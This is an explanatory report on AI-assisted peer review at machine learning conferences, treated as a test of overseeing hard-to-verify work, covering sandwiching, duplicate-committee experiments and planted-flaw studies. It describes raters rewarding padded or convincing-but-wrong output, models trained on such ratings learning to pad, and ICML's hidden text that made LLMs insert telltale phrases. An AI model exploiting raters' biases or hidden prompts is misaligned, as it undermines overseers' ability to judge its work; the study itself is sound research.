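# AI-assisted peer review as a test case for overseeing hard-to-verify expert work

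## Peer review at machine learning conferences as an oversight problem

In peer review, researchers judge their colleagues' work before a journal or conference publishes it. In machine learning, this is done mainly for large annual conferences such as ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR and AAAI. Researchers submit full papers, and thousands of volunteers review them over a few weeks. ICML and NeurIPS lately accept about a quarter of submissions, and an acceptance can make a young researcher's career. Since 2023, many of the volunteers have turned to large language models (LLMs) for help. These reviewers have to decide, for each paper, how far to trust an LLM's assessment of technical work that they may not fully understand.

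### From submission to decision

At ICML 2026, authors had to submit by 28 January. Over the next two weeks, reviewers listed their areas of expertise and "bid" on the papers they wanted to read, and the organisers matched papers to reviewers. Each paper also got an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees its reviewers. ICML told area chairs to check that every paper had four qualified reviewers and to make sure it received at least three good reviews.

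Reviewers had four weeks to read their papers, critique each one and score it. On ICML's form they rate soundness (whether the claims are correct and well supported), presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Reviewers who choose 1, 2 or 3 concede that they did not carefully check the maths and other details, and only those who choose 5 state that they did. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report an average confidence of about 3.6 across nearly 17,000 papers at the conference, so in many reviews the reviewer probably did not claim to have checked the maths. ICML also expected reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not the appendices, where authors usually put their full proofs.

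Authors could start responding to the reviews on 24 March. After this response, called the rebuttal, ICML allowed one reply from the reviewer and one more from the authors, each of at most 5,000 characters. The reviewers and area chair then discussed the paper where the authors could not see. By 13 April, the area chair had to recommend a decision and write a meta-review, which sets out the case for accepting or rejecting the paper. Senior area chairs discussed the borderline papers, and the program chairs, who run the conference, made the final decisions. Authors were notified on 30 April. ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions.

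Reviewers' scores alone do not decide whether a paper is accepted. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes area chairs who found serious problems that every reviewer had missed, which led to the rejection of highly rated papers. Other area chairs argued for papers that the reviewers disliked, often successfully. The program chairs also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors, while staying silent or critical in the private discussion, so final scores may not reflect what reviewers believed.

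### Why expert attention ran short

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023, a little over a quarter of the 2026 figure. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that AAAI grew from about 15,000 submissions for its 2025 meeting to more than 30,000 for 2026. The larger number counts abstracts registered in advance; *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026) puts the number of papers actually submitted at nearly 26,000. ICLR 2026 had 19,490 papers under review. Social media figures for ICLR 2027 are higher than any of these, but rough at best. Hiemstra (2026) wrote of 60,000 submissions and attached a screenshot of a table with 55,972, without an official source for either.

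The number of reviewers roughly kept pace with submissions, but experienced people are harder to find. AAAI nearly tripled its committee, to over 28,000 people, while submissions doubled. At ICML, main-track reviewers wrote about five reviews each and each area chair oversaw about fourteen papers, which is a heavy but not impossible load on top of a job. NeurIPS had to fill area chair posts from self-nominations in 2025 and ended up with more first-timers. Its chairs add that even veterans struggle with topics so new that hardly anyone is expert in them yet. Conferences also draft reviewers from among their authors, and many of the new authors cannot do the work. *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), from ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main language-technology conferences, reports that 38% of roughly 17,000 submissions in May 2026 came from authors with no available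 publication record. Since October, each submission there must come with a qualified reviewer or chair, or enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity.

Poor reviewing makes the problem worse because noisy scores give authors a reason to submit more borderline work and hope to get lucky. ICML pointed this out when it introduced a scheme for authors to rank their own papers.

AI has made critiques very cheap to produce. For AAAI-26, Biswas and colleagues used an AI system to write full reviews of 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under a dollar a paper. The cost of an expert who can tell whether a critique is right has not fallen.

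### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching design

AI safety researchers call a general version of this difficulty scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the human supervisor cannot readily do or check alone. The problem arises with hard-to-verify work, whose quality no quick test or agreed answer key can settle. Anyone can check a program that sorts a list by running it, but there is no comparable test for a research paper. The worry is that developers train AI systems partly on human approval, and a supervisor who cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing but wrong one will reward both.

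Testing a method of oversight requires someone who knows the right answers, but that person could have done the supervising themselves. Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this problem in a 2021 essay, "The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models". In her approach, called "sandwiching", the AI system is better at the chosen task than one group of people and worse than a more expert group. The less expert group tries to get the best possible answers out of the AI without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. If the less expert group does well, there is some reason to hope that the same method will work later on tasks where no one can mark the results.

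Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested the design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants chatted with an LLM that was often wrong while answering multiple-choice questions, some from exams in specialist subjects and others about passages too long to read in the time allowed. With its help, they scored higher than both the LLM alone and unaided people. The result is encouraging, but the questions had known correct answers.

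Peer review already has most of the parts of a sandwiching experiment: a reviewer working outside their own subfield, an AI system with wide knowledge of the literature, and a few specialists who could judge the outcome. The problem is that specialists often disagree about the same paper, and there is no answer key to show which of them is right. The comparison with AI oversight has other limits too. For example, conferences do not normally train the AI on the reviewers' verdicts.

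### Who judges and who checks

Conferences and their reviewers have put AI into the process in quite different positions, and evidence about one does not transfer easily to another.

Most official trials have the AI advise a human judge. At AAAI-26, every main-track paper in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and people made all the decisions. AAAI-27 will keep the AI review but show it to reviewers only after they have submitted their own. This is a better design for learning from the trial, because reviewers can't have copied their submitted opinions from the AI. For 2026, NeurIPS designed a randomized experiment in which consenting reviewers are assigned to work with no LLM, an LLM they can use as they like, or an LLM with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without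 knowing which group they came from. AI advice can also go to authors instead of reviewers, as with a Google tool that gives ICLR 2027 authors private comments on their drafts before the deadline.

In a different arrangement, the AI judges and a human checks its verdict. People usually mean this when they talk about scalable oversight, and at conferences it happens largely out of view. ICML 2026 had two policies on LLM use, and even the permissive one forbade reviewers to delegate their judgment, for instance by asking an LLM for a paper's weaknesses. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 36.5% of reviewers under that policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. When a reviewer delegates judgment, the area chair is also checking an AI system's verdict, submitted under a person's name. The area chair may not know this, because ICML did not tell area chairs which policy a reviewer was under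 and instructed them to take a review at face value unless the signs of AI authorship were severe.

The remaining option is to let the AI judge alone, which AAAI rules out for decisions. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, report that some venues are trying out fully automated reviewers, and argue that today's systems should not write reviews at all. Their argument may well be right for an AI reviewer that nobody checks but too strong for one that advises a careful human, who can discard its bad comments. For the same reason, if reviewers find AI comments useful, that is weak support for letting the AI decide.

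### Which parts of a review a person can check

How well a person can check an AI review varies greatly from one sentence of the review to the next. Suppose a paper proposes a new schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment a neural network makes at each step of training. The paper proves that training under this schedule always converges for a certain class of problems, and reports that it reaches the usual accuracy in 30% fewer steps on two image datasets. It also claims that nobody has proposed the schedule before and that it will make large models cheaper to train. An AI system reviews the paper and makes five complaints.

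The review reports that the paper credits a key lemma to a 2019 article that does not exist. Anyone with a search engine can confirm this in minutes, but ICML still had to write rules for such cases. A reference counts as fabricated if no document has a title close to the one given. It does not count as fabricated if the authors' names contain a few misspellings or belong to another publication, which is a common mistake in reference files. If the article exists but does not contain the lemma, someone has to read it to find out.

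Suppose an AI reviewer objects that one step of a proof swaps a limit and an average without the conditions that permit the swap. A mathematician who knows which line to look at can often settle that within the hour. Finding the line unaided might take a day, and establishing that the proof has no error means working through all of it. So an AI system is much easier to oversee when it reports an error than when it reports none. Authors are well placed to do this kind of checking. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that when ICML authors tried the tool, 35.4% of respondents with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. That figure relies on the authors' own accounts and cannot include gaps that the tool missed.

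The complaint about the experiments is that the authors tuned their own schedule over fifty settings but ran the standard one at its defaults. A reviewer can confirm this by reading the set-up, but checking whether the 30% would hold up in a fair comparison requires a rerun, with code and computing time that few reviewers have. Without a rerun, even experts can only guess how much the tuning mattered.

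On novelty, the AI points to an old control-engineering paper with the same schedule under another name. The reviewer can look it up, but must then decide whether applying the idea to neural networks is a contribution. ICML's guidance explicitly allows creative combinations of existing ideas to count as original. If the AI had called the schedule new, the claim would be harder to check, because no search can prove that no predecessor exists.

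Finally the AI predicts that few people will use the method. Nothing available at the time of review can confirm or refute that.

The complaints are ranked from easy to impossible to check, according to how much effort a person needs to confirm each one. That effort need not match how hard the complaint was for the AI to produce. The AAAI-26 system made a related division, using a code interpreter in the stages on evaluations and correctness and web search in the stage on significance. Running code can expose a wrong calculation. A search can find the old control-engineering paper but can't establish how much it matters.

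The overall score doesn't show a reviewer's reasons for giving it. By ICML's definitions, a 2 can mean technical flaws, weak evaluation or writing too poor to follow, so two reviewers who both give a 2 may disagree about what is wrong with the paper.

### Judging the judges without an answer key

Researchers can plant some kinds of known errors in papers and check who finds them. For most of what a review contains, they need a proxy for correctness, usually agreement, preference or later impact.

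Agreement between judges is the most natural measure, but it fails when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge's score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average of n scores then has an error variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Extra judges keep improving the average if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but if the errors are positively correlated, the variance never drops below ρσ², however many judges there are. AI reviewers seem vulnerable to this problem. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, against 0.15 between AI and human scores. Some of the 0.49 must come from real differences between papers, so it is not an estimate of ρ. But a panel of AI reviewers could agree and still be wrong, and the low correlation with human scores does not show whether the AI or the human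 scores are wrong.

Preference means asking authors, reviewers or area chairs which reviews they find better. This works when they can judge the quality of a review. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2022, which Kim and colleagues cite, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had padded without adding useful information. LLMs easily produce long, fluent text that sounds specific. Kim and colleagues measured quality by area chairs' ratings, and they concede that area chairs may give higher ratings to reviews that look better without being more accurate.

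Later impact, usually measured by citations, at least comes from outside the review process, but it comes years late and depends on how famous the authors are and how fashionable the topic is. Acceptance also affects impact by giving a paper a ready audience. And impact doesn't track soundness, which ICML asks reviewers to assess separately. A paper with a broken proof can collect citations for years if other people find the method useful.

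## Experiments that review the same paper twice

Agreement between AI and human reviewers is hard to interpret without knowing how often human reviewers agree with each other. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by putting about a tenth of its submissions through two separate reviews. Both experiments predate ChatGPT, so they show how people judged papers before LLMs were available to help.

### Two committees for each paper

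In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back on the experiment they ran as program chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions and split the reviewers at random into two committees. They divided the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had experts in every area. Each committee reviewed all 170 papers and made its own decisions. The reviewers did not know which papers were in the experiment, but the area chairs did, and so did the authors, who had to write two rebuttals. Four papers dropped out, and the committees disagreed on 43 of the other 166, or 25.9%. Before the results came in, Cortes guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%.

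Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report on a repeat they ran as program chairs in 2021, with about five times as many papers. They gave each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random between two copies of the paper. This time the committees knew nothing about the experiment. Authors learned of it just before they received their reviews. If either committee wanted to accept a paper, the conference accepted it unless it had a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. The analysis covers the 882 papers still under review when the reviews went out.

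Some authors put more effort into one copy than the other. In 50 cases they replied only to the reviewers of the copy with the higher average score. The conference accepted just two of these papers, so these cases can't account for many of the disagreements.

### Why 23% disagreement changes half of the accepted list

The 2021 decisions came out like this:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
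|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 462 |

Authors withdrew the remaining 118 papers after seeing their reviews.

The first committee alone accepted 107 papers and the second alone accepted 96, so they disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers (23.0%). In total, the first committee accepted 206 papers and the second 195, for a total of 401 acceptances. In 203 of those 401 cases (50.6%), the other committee rejected the paper. So rerunning the conference with new reviewers would replace about half of the accepted papers.

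Both percentages are based on the same 203 papers, on which the committees disagreed. The first is their share of all papers in the experiment, most of which both committees rejected, and the second is their share of the two committees' combined acceptances. If the committees disagree on a fraction d of papers and accept a fraction a on average, the share of the accepted list that changes from one committee to the other is d/(2a). Here that is 0.230/(2 × 0.227), or 0.506. In 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 papers and made a total of 87 acceptances, which gives 43/87, or 49%. That experiment was small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimated that the true figure was between about 38% and 62%.

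Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them, and each would reject 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. For the real committees, both figures were about 35% lower, which puts them roughly a third of the way from random selection to perfect agreement.

Even that is a little generous, because it counts the 118 withdrawn papers as agreement although no committee made a decision on them. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves them out and gets 203 disagreements among 764 papers, or 26.6%. The disagreement rate expected by chance also rises, to 38.7%, and the improvement over chance falls to 31%. The share of the accepted list that changes is still 50.6%, because the list never included withdrawn papers.

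### Stricter selection makes the list less stable

NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks, called orals and spotlights, and presents the rest as posters. Area chairs also noted which posters they would not mind rejecting and which rejected papers they would not mind accepting. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these labels to work out what would have happened if the bar for acceptance had been higher or lower.

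| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Committees disagree | Accepted list that changes | Change expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All except the weakest posters | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Near misses added | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

(The paper gives 5.8% for disagreement in the top row, but its own counts come to 48 of 882.)

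As the bar for acceptance rises, the committees disagree on fewer papers because they accept fewer. But they also agree on a smaller share of the papers they accept, and at the highest bar their agreement is barely better than random. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and the other chose 25, and only three were on both lists.

In 26 of those 54 choices for talks (48%), the other committee rejected the paper outright. For ordinary posters, the figure was 177 of 347 (51%). The other committee was therefore about as likely to reject a paper chosen for a talk as one accepted as a poster. The numbers are small, and the chairs chose talks partly for their appeal to a broad audience, which may be more a matter of taste than a score is. Still, a different set of reviewers would probably have picked mostly different papers for talks, which matters to anyone who uses NeurIPS talks as examples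 of the best papers.

### How reliable is one reviewer?

Scores carry more information than accept-or-reject decisions. In 2021, the two committees' average scores for a paper had a correlation of 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end. In 2014, the correlation was 0.55. These are correlations between averages, so a single reviewer's scores must be less reliable.

The NeurIPS chairs did not publish the following estimate, but it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a score is the sum of a part that all suitable reviewers would share and a part peculiar to the individual. Let r be the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. This is also the correlation between two single reviewers of the same paper. Averaging k reviewers leaves the shared variance at r and shrinks the individual variance to (1 − r)/k. The correlation R between two such averages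 is therefore

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which is known as the Spearman-Brown formula. Solving it for r gives

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R).

With R = 0.58 and three reviewers per committee, r is 0.58/1.84, or about 0.32. With four reviewers, it is 0.26. Huang gets the same two figures and counted an average of 3.9 reviews per paper in public NeurIPS 2021 data, so 0.26 may be closer. Either way, only about 30% of the variation in one reviewer's scores reflects something other reviewers would also see in the paper.

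The formula treats reviewers as interchangeable and their scores as measurements on an even scale. It also assumes that the individual parts of their scores are independent, which is doubtful once reviewers have discussed a paper. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, reanalysed 298 of the papers from 2021 whose reviews are public. They found that reviewers agreed more with members of their own committee than with members of the other. This would make 0.3 somewhat too low, but the scores from before the discussion give nearly the same answer (0.31 with three reviewers), so the error is probably small. Because shared mistakes count as agreement, r measures consistency, not accuracy.

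Cortes and Lawrence estimated a higher figure for 2014. They modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's general leniency and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. The fitted variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so with leniency removed, half of the variance in scores is shared and half is subjective. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. However, one-half is the shared fraction for a single reviewer, and committees of three such reviewers should have a correlation of 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between committees implies a shared fraction of 0.29 for one reviewer, in line with 2021. Discussion between reviewers may explain part of the gap. Huang points out, about a similar model, that when reviewers move towards each other's scores, the added agreement wrongly appears in the model as information about the paper.

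If r is 0.3, adding reviewers improves agreement between committees only slowly. Two committees would each need about 9 reviewers per paper for their average scores to have a correlation of 0.8, and 21 for 0.9. No conference can recruit enough human experts for that.

### Later citations and the authors' own rankings

Both experiments compare reviewers only with other reviewers, so they can't show which committee was right. As an outside check, Cortes and Lawrence collected citation counts for the 414 accepted papers seven years after the conference. The correlation between a paper's review score and the logarithm of its citation count was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' judgments of whether a paper might have a major impact correlated slightly better, at 0.16, and their confidence in their own reviews correlated best, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly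 written papers both make reviewers confident and attract citations.

They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. Among these, higher scores went with more citations, but the correlation was only 0.22. One rejected paper now has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. This fits the 2021 results for talks, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation look smaller.

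Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked NeurIPS 2021 authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. The authors gave their rankings before any reviews existed, so the rankings were not a reaction to rejection. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. Authors know their papers better than any reviewer, but when two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed 32% of the time. Random rankings would disagree 50% of the time.

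For comparison, if scores follow a bell curve, two committees whose average scores correlate at 0.58 would rank a random pair of papers in opposite orders about 30% of the time. So co-authors seem to disagree about as often as committees do. The comparison is rough because two papers by the same people are probably closer in quality than two random submissions, co-authors may favour whichever paper they worked on most, and only about a third of the requested rankings came in. Even so, if papers had a true quality that anyone could see with enough care, co-authors should have agreed much more often.

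### Careless reviewing or real disagreement?

These results have two possible explanations. Reviewers may be careless, skimming papers, misreading them and missing errors, in which case a more careful committee would get the right answer. Or competent reviewers may read a paper properly and still disagree about its worth.

There is some evidence of carelessness. Area chairs told Beygelzimer and colleagues of cases where one committee found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work and the other did not. Liu and colleagues had an LLM check reviewers' concrete criticisms against the papers, and it found that the papers contradicted 18% of them. That figure may be too high, because the LLM read the final versions. Most of these criticisms were that something was missing, and the authors may have added it after the review.

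But plain errors seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement. Of the papers that just one committee wanted, the 2021 chairs rejected only four for a fatal flaw. They also showed the area chairs the other committee's reviews, asked for their opinion, and got answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. People don't like to admit mistakes, so the 7% is probably too low. The borderline answers are more convincing, because area chairs had marked many of these papers as close calls before they knew of any disagreement. Treating such close calls as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%.

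If careless reviewers were the main problem, we would also expect committees to disagree more as conferences grew. Lawrence (2024) reports in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* that the 2014 chairs looked for reviewers with at least two papers at leading venues, and that most of the 1,474 reviewers had four papers to read. By 2021 there were more than 8,000 reviewers, and the committees agreed about as well as before. A moderate change could easily go undetected in a sample of 166 papers. But Huang used public scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR in each year from 2017 to 2025, and found no robust trend even though submissions grew 24-fold.

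Reviewers also notice different things. Liu and colleagues used an LLM to split the reviews into single points and match them up. The other committee had raised only 34% of a reviewer's points in any form, and 81% of the issues were each raised by just one reviewer. Two reviewers can both be careful and right and still give different scores because one looked hard at the experiments and the other at the theory.

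Close calls, differences of opinion and limited attention probably account for more of the disagreement than carelessness does. Reviewers may still be careless, though, because if both committees miss the same broken proof, the experiment counts it as agreement. Measuring how often that happens requires papers with known errors.

### Human decisions as a yardstick for AI

To the extent that carelessness is the cause, human decisions are a noisy measurement of something real. An AI reviewer that disagrees with a committee may then be right, so it is better to compare the AI with the average of many reviewers. The noise also limits how well any AI can appear to do. Even if an AI predicted exactly the average score that all suitable reviewers would give, its scores would correlate at only 0.76 (√0.58) with one committee's average and about 0.55 with a single reviewer's score.

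To the extent that reviewers' disagreement is real, averaging more of their scores gives a steadier measure of what the community likes, but not a more correct judgment of the paper. An AI system trained to match that average would learn one mix of tastes and apply it to every paper. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, since otherwise the same kind of paper loses out every time. An unusual paper that one committee dislikes can find a more receptive committee next year, but it would not have that chance if the same AI system judged it at every conference. For overall merit, then, matching human decisions shows only that an AI system's judgments are typical. Evidence that they are right has to come from questions with a definite answer, such as whether a proof holds.

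The simplest measure, the percentage of decisions on which AI and humans agree, is misleading under either explanation. The two 2021 committees agreed on 77.0% of papers, while a program that rejected every paper would have agreed with them on 77.3%, on average. Consistency can be misleading too. *APRES* (2026), which presents an AI system for revising and evaluating papers, uses the 23% and 25.9% disagreement rates as human benchmarks and reports that committees of LLMs are more consistent. They may well be, but Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees would be perfectly consistent if both accepted papers based on the length of their reference lists.

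These human benchmarks are also getting old. No conference appears to have repeated the experiment in 2025 or 2026, and Huang, writing in October 2026, still counts the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a November proposal for redesigning conference review, starts from the same two experiments. The AI-assistance trial that NeurIPS designed for 2026 does not use duplicate committees. The extra work is one likely reason, since the 2021 experiment added about 10% to the committee's workload. Huang's method needs only public scores, but it cannot fully replace duplicate committees. It predicted 21.9% disagreement when checked against the 2021 experiment with four reviewers per committee, but the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of the papers they decided.

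## Tests of how carefully human reviewers check

Duplicate committees can't reveal errors that both miss. To measure how often reviewers miss errors, Nihar Shah, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who studies peer review, and his team wrote flawed papers and had a leading AI conference review them.

### The flaw that one review in 79 caught

In an experiment that Shah describes in section 10.1.2 of his survey of peer-review research, a team wrote one paper and made three variants of it, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. They put the errors in the main text so that reviewers who skipped the appendices could still find them. The program chairs collaborated, and an ethics board approved the plan in advance. The conference's review process produced 79 reviews, only one of which identified the flaw. Kim and colleagues cite Shah's survey for this result. Shah's slides on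 the NeurIPS website outline the design and date the experiment to 2022–24, but do not name the conference.

*Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025), a student newspaper's account of a talk by Shah, reports that 54 reviewers made no comment on the flawed part, 19 believed it was sound, and one wrote that it looked "really fishy". These figures add up to 74, leaving five of the 79 reviews unaccounted for. The newspaper ties the figures to the most blatant of the three errors, but they probably cover all three, since their total is so close to 79.

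According to Makkuni, GPT-4 caught the most obvious error on every run, so at least that one could be found from the text alone. The 54 reviewers who said nothing about the claim may not have checked it. The 19 who vouched for the false claim are more worrying, because their reviews would have given an area chair more reason to trust the flawed result than if nobody had mentioned it.

Shah lists generalisability as an important limitation, and all 79 reviews concern versions of a single paper. Another paper with a different kind of error might have given a very different rate. Even if the reviews were a fair sample, the true detection rate could be as high as about 7%. At that rate, four independent reviewers would have a 25% chance of catching the flaw. At the observed rate of 1.3%, the chance would be 5%, and two separate committees of four would both miss the flaw about 90% of the time.

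Reviewers seem to have done better in other tests. Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, cite four experiments at medical journals, published between 1998 and 2008, in which flawed papers frequently got past reviewers. But they call the reviewers' success rate comparable to that of GPT-4, which found the planted error in 7 of 13 short papers. Even half that rate would be far above the 1 in 79 at the AI conference. The conference result is therefore good evidence that a serious error can get past dozens of reviewers, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often reviewers miss errors in general.

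Reviewers' stated confidence does not seem to help area chairs identify careful reviewers. Kim and colleagues report that Shah found no correlation between reviewers' self-reported confidence or expertise and the quality of their reviews. He assessed quality by objective criteria, such as whether a review made false or unsupported claims and whether it gave specific feedback.

### Padded reviews get higher marks

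An area chair with fourteen papers can't recheck every paper, so they have to judge the reviews largely by reading them. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested how reliably people judged reviews this way at NeurIPS 2022.

For the randomised part of the study, the researchers took ten reviews of ten different papers and wrote a longer version of each. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and turned section headings into introductory sentences. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful. They then recruited 458 reviewers and area chairs who worked in related areas but had not handled these papers. Each person received one paper and either the original or the padded version of its review, chosen at random. About 23 people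 rated each version.

The padded reviews scored an average of 4.29 out of 7, against 3.73 for the originals. Evaluators also rated each review on four narrower criteria, and padding raised all of those scores too:

| Criterion | Scale | Increase in average score | Chance that a padded version beats the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 7 points | 0.56 | 64% |
| Covers all required aspects | 5 points | 0.83 | 71% |
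| Constructive | 5 points | 0.37 | 60% |
| Well supported | 5 points | 0.31 | 59% |
| Understands the paper | 5 points | 0.25 | 57% |

(The last column counts a tie as half a win, so 50% would mean no effect.)

Coverage scores rose the most, although the padded reviews covered nothing that the originals had left out. Area chairs were somewhat less susceptible than reviewers (the overall score rose by 0.39 among area chairs and 0.58 among reviewers), but only 124 area chairs took part.

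An increase of 0.56 points on a seven-point scale is large compared with the differences in quality between reviews. Goldberg and colleagues estimated those differences from the main part of the study, in which 7,740 people evaluated 9,870 reviews. The standard deviation is about 0.76 points once individual evaluators' leniency and personal opinions are removed. Padding an average review would therefore lift it above roughly three-quarters of all reviews. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate of quality may itself include a shared liking for long reviews.

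Evaluators also disagreed with each other. When two people rated the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they ranked the reviews in opposite orders about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. NeurIPS 2016 paper reviewers disagreed at a similar rate, 25% to 30%. So asking people to evaluate reviews brings back much of the noise found in reviewing papers.

Authors are also biased towards reviews that recommend accepting their papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 cases in which an author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and other evaluators had rated them about equally. On average, authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher, a difference two and a half times the effect of padding.

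Participants were volunteers who knew that their ratings had no consequences, and they might have read more closely if a prize or a penalty had depended on the result. Ratings of reviews still have some value. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which journal editors rated reviews of a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, and the ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws the reviewers had reported.

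### What this means for rating AI output

The padding experiment matters to anyone who rates AI output by how good it looks. Evaluators with relevant expertise and access to the paper still gave higher marks for text that added nothing. Length is easier to judge than correctness, which requires going back to the paper to check each criticism. An LLM can easily produce 500 extra words, and its padding is probably harder to spot than a copied abstract.

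More raters would not solve the problem, because a shared liking for long reviews is a correlated error that averaging leaves in place.

If a developer then trains a model on such ratings, the model learns to write at length whether or not the extra text helps. Replacing human raters with AI raters does not simply remove the bias, because Goldberg and colleagues cite research showing that LLM judges share it and that training on their judgments can push other models towards long answers. The bias is also a reason for caution about the slightly higher ratings that area chairs gave to the longer reviews written under ICML 2026's permissive policy.

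A safer approach is to ask raters for something they can check, such as how many of a review's criticisms they confirmed in the paper. This takes longer and still would not reveal errors that the review did not mention.

### Complaints, deadlines and sanctions

Few studies plant flaws in papers to test reviewers, so most evidence about reviewers' effort comes from cruder measures. At the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), authors flagged 12.9% of reviews for poor quality, mainly because the criticisms were vague or superficial (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*).

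Authors' bias against negative reviews probably inflates the 12.9%, but authors have little reason to report a careless review that favours them. If a reviewer praises a paper and overlooks an error in its main theorem, the authors may not know about the error either. The complaint rate therefore mostly leaves out the kind of failure that Shah's experiment measured.

A second measure comes from ICLR 2025, for which Thakkar and colleagues built an AI system to comment on vague criticisms, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks in reviews. Of the 22,467 reviews randomly selected for comments, the system rated only 2,692 (12%) good enough to need none. This is weak evidence that the other 88% were poor, because the developers had refined the system on 50 reviews they already considered bad, which may have made it too likely to flag problems. Most reviewers also submitted their reviews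 two or three days before the deadline, which suggests that they may have rushed.

Some groups of reviewers put in more effort than others. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020) describes a trial at ICML 2020 in which the organisers recruited and trained new reviewers. These reviewers were more active than the main pool at every stage, and their reviews exceeded area chairs' expectations more often. They rated their own expertise considerably lower than other reviewers rated theirs, but were about as confident in their reviews. The organisers picked these people through a special process, which could explain much of the difference in activity. The quality result also depends on area chairs' ratings, which have the weaknesses Goldberg and colleagues found.

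Conferences have started to punish reviewers' misconduct, but mainly the kinds they can detect. In March 2026, ICML desk-rejected about 500 submissions, around 2% of the total, because authors who were also reviewers had used LLMs after agreeing to a policy that banned them. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that the organisers caught them with hidden text that made an LLM put telltale phrases into its review. According to *AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ICML deleted all of a reviewer's reviews if it found that an LLM had written more than half of them. This check would not catch someone who skimmed five papers and wrote five careless reviews by hand. ICML's rules also allow penalties for low-quality reviews, but someone first has to notice that a review is bad.

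### Invented citations in accepted papers

Reviewers miss some invented references, even though these are among the easiest errors to confirm. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. A few weeks earlier, GPTZero had found 50 invented citations in papers under review for ICLR 2026.

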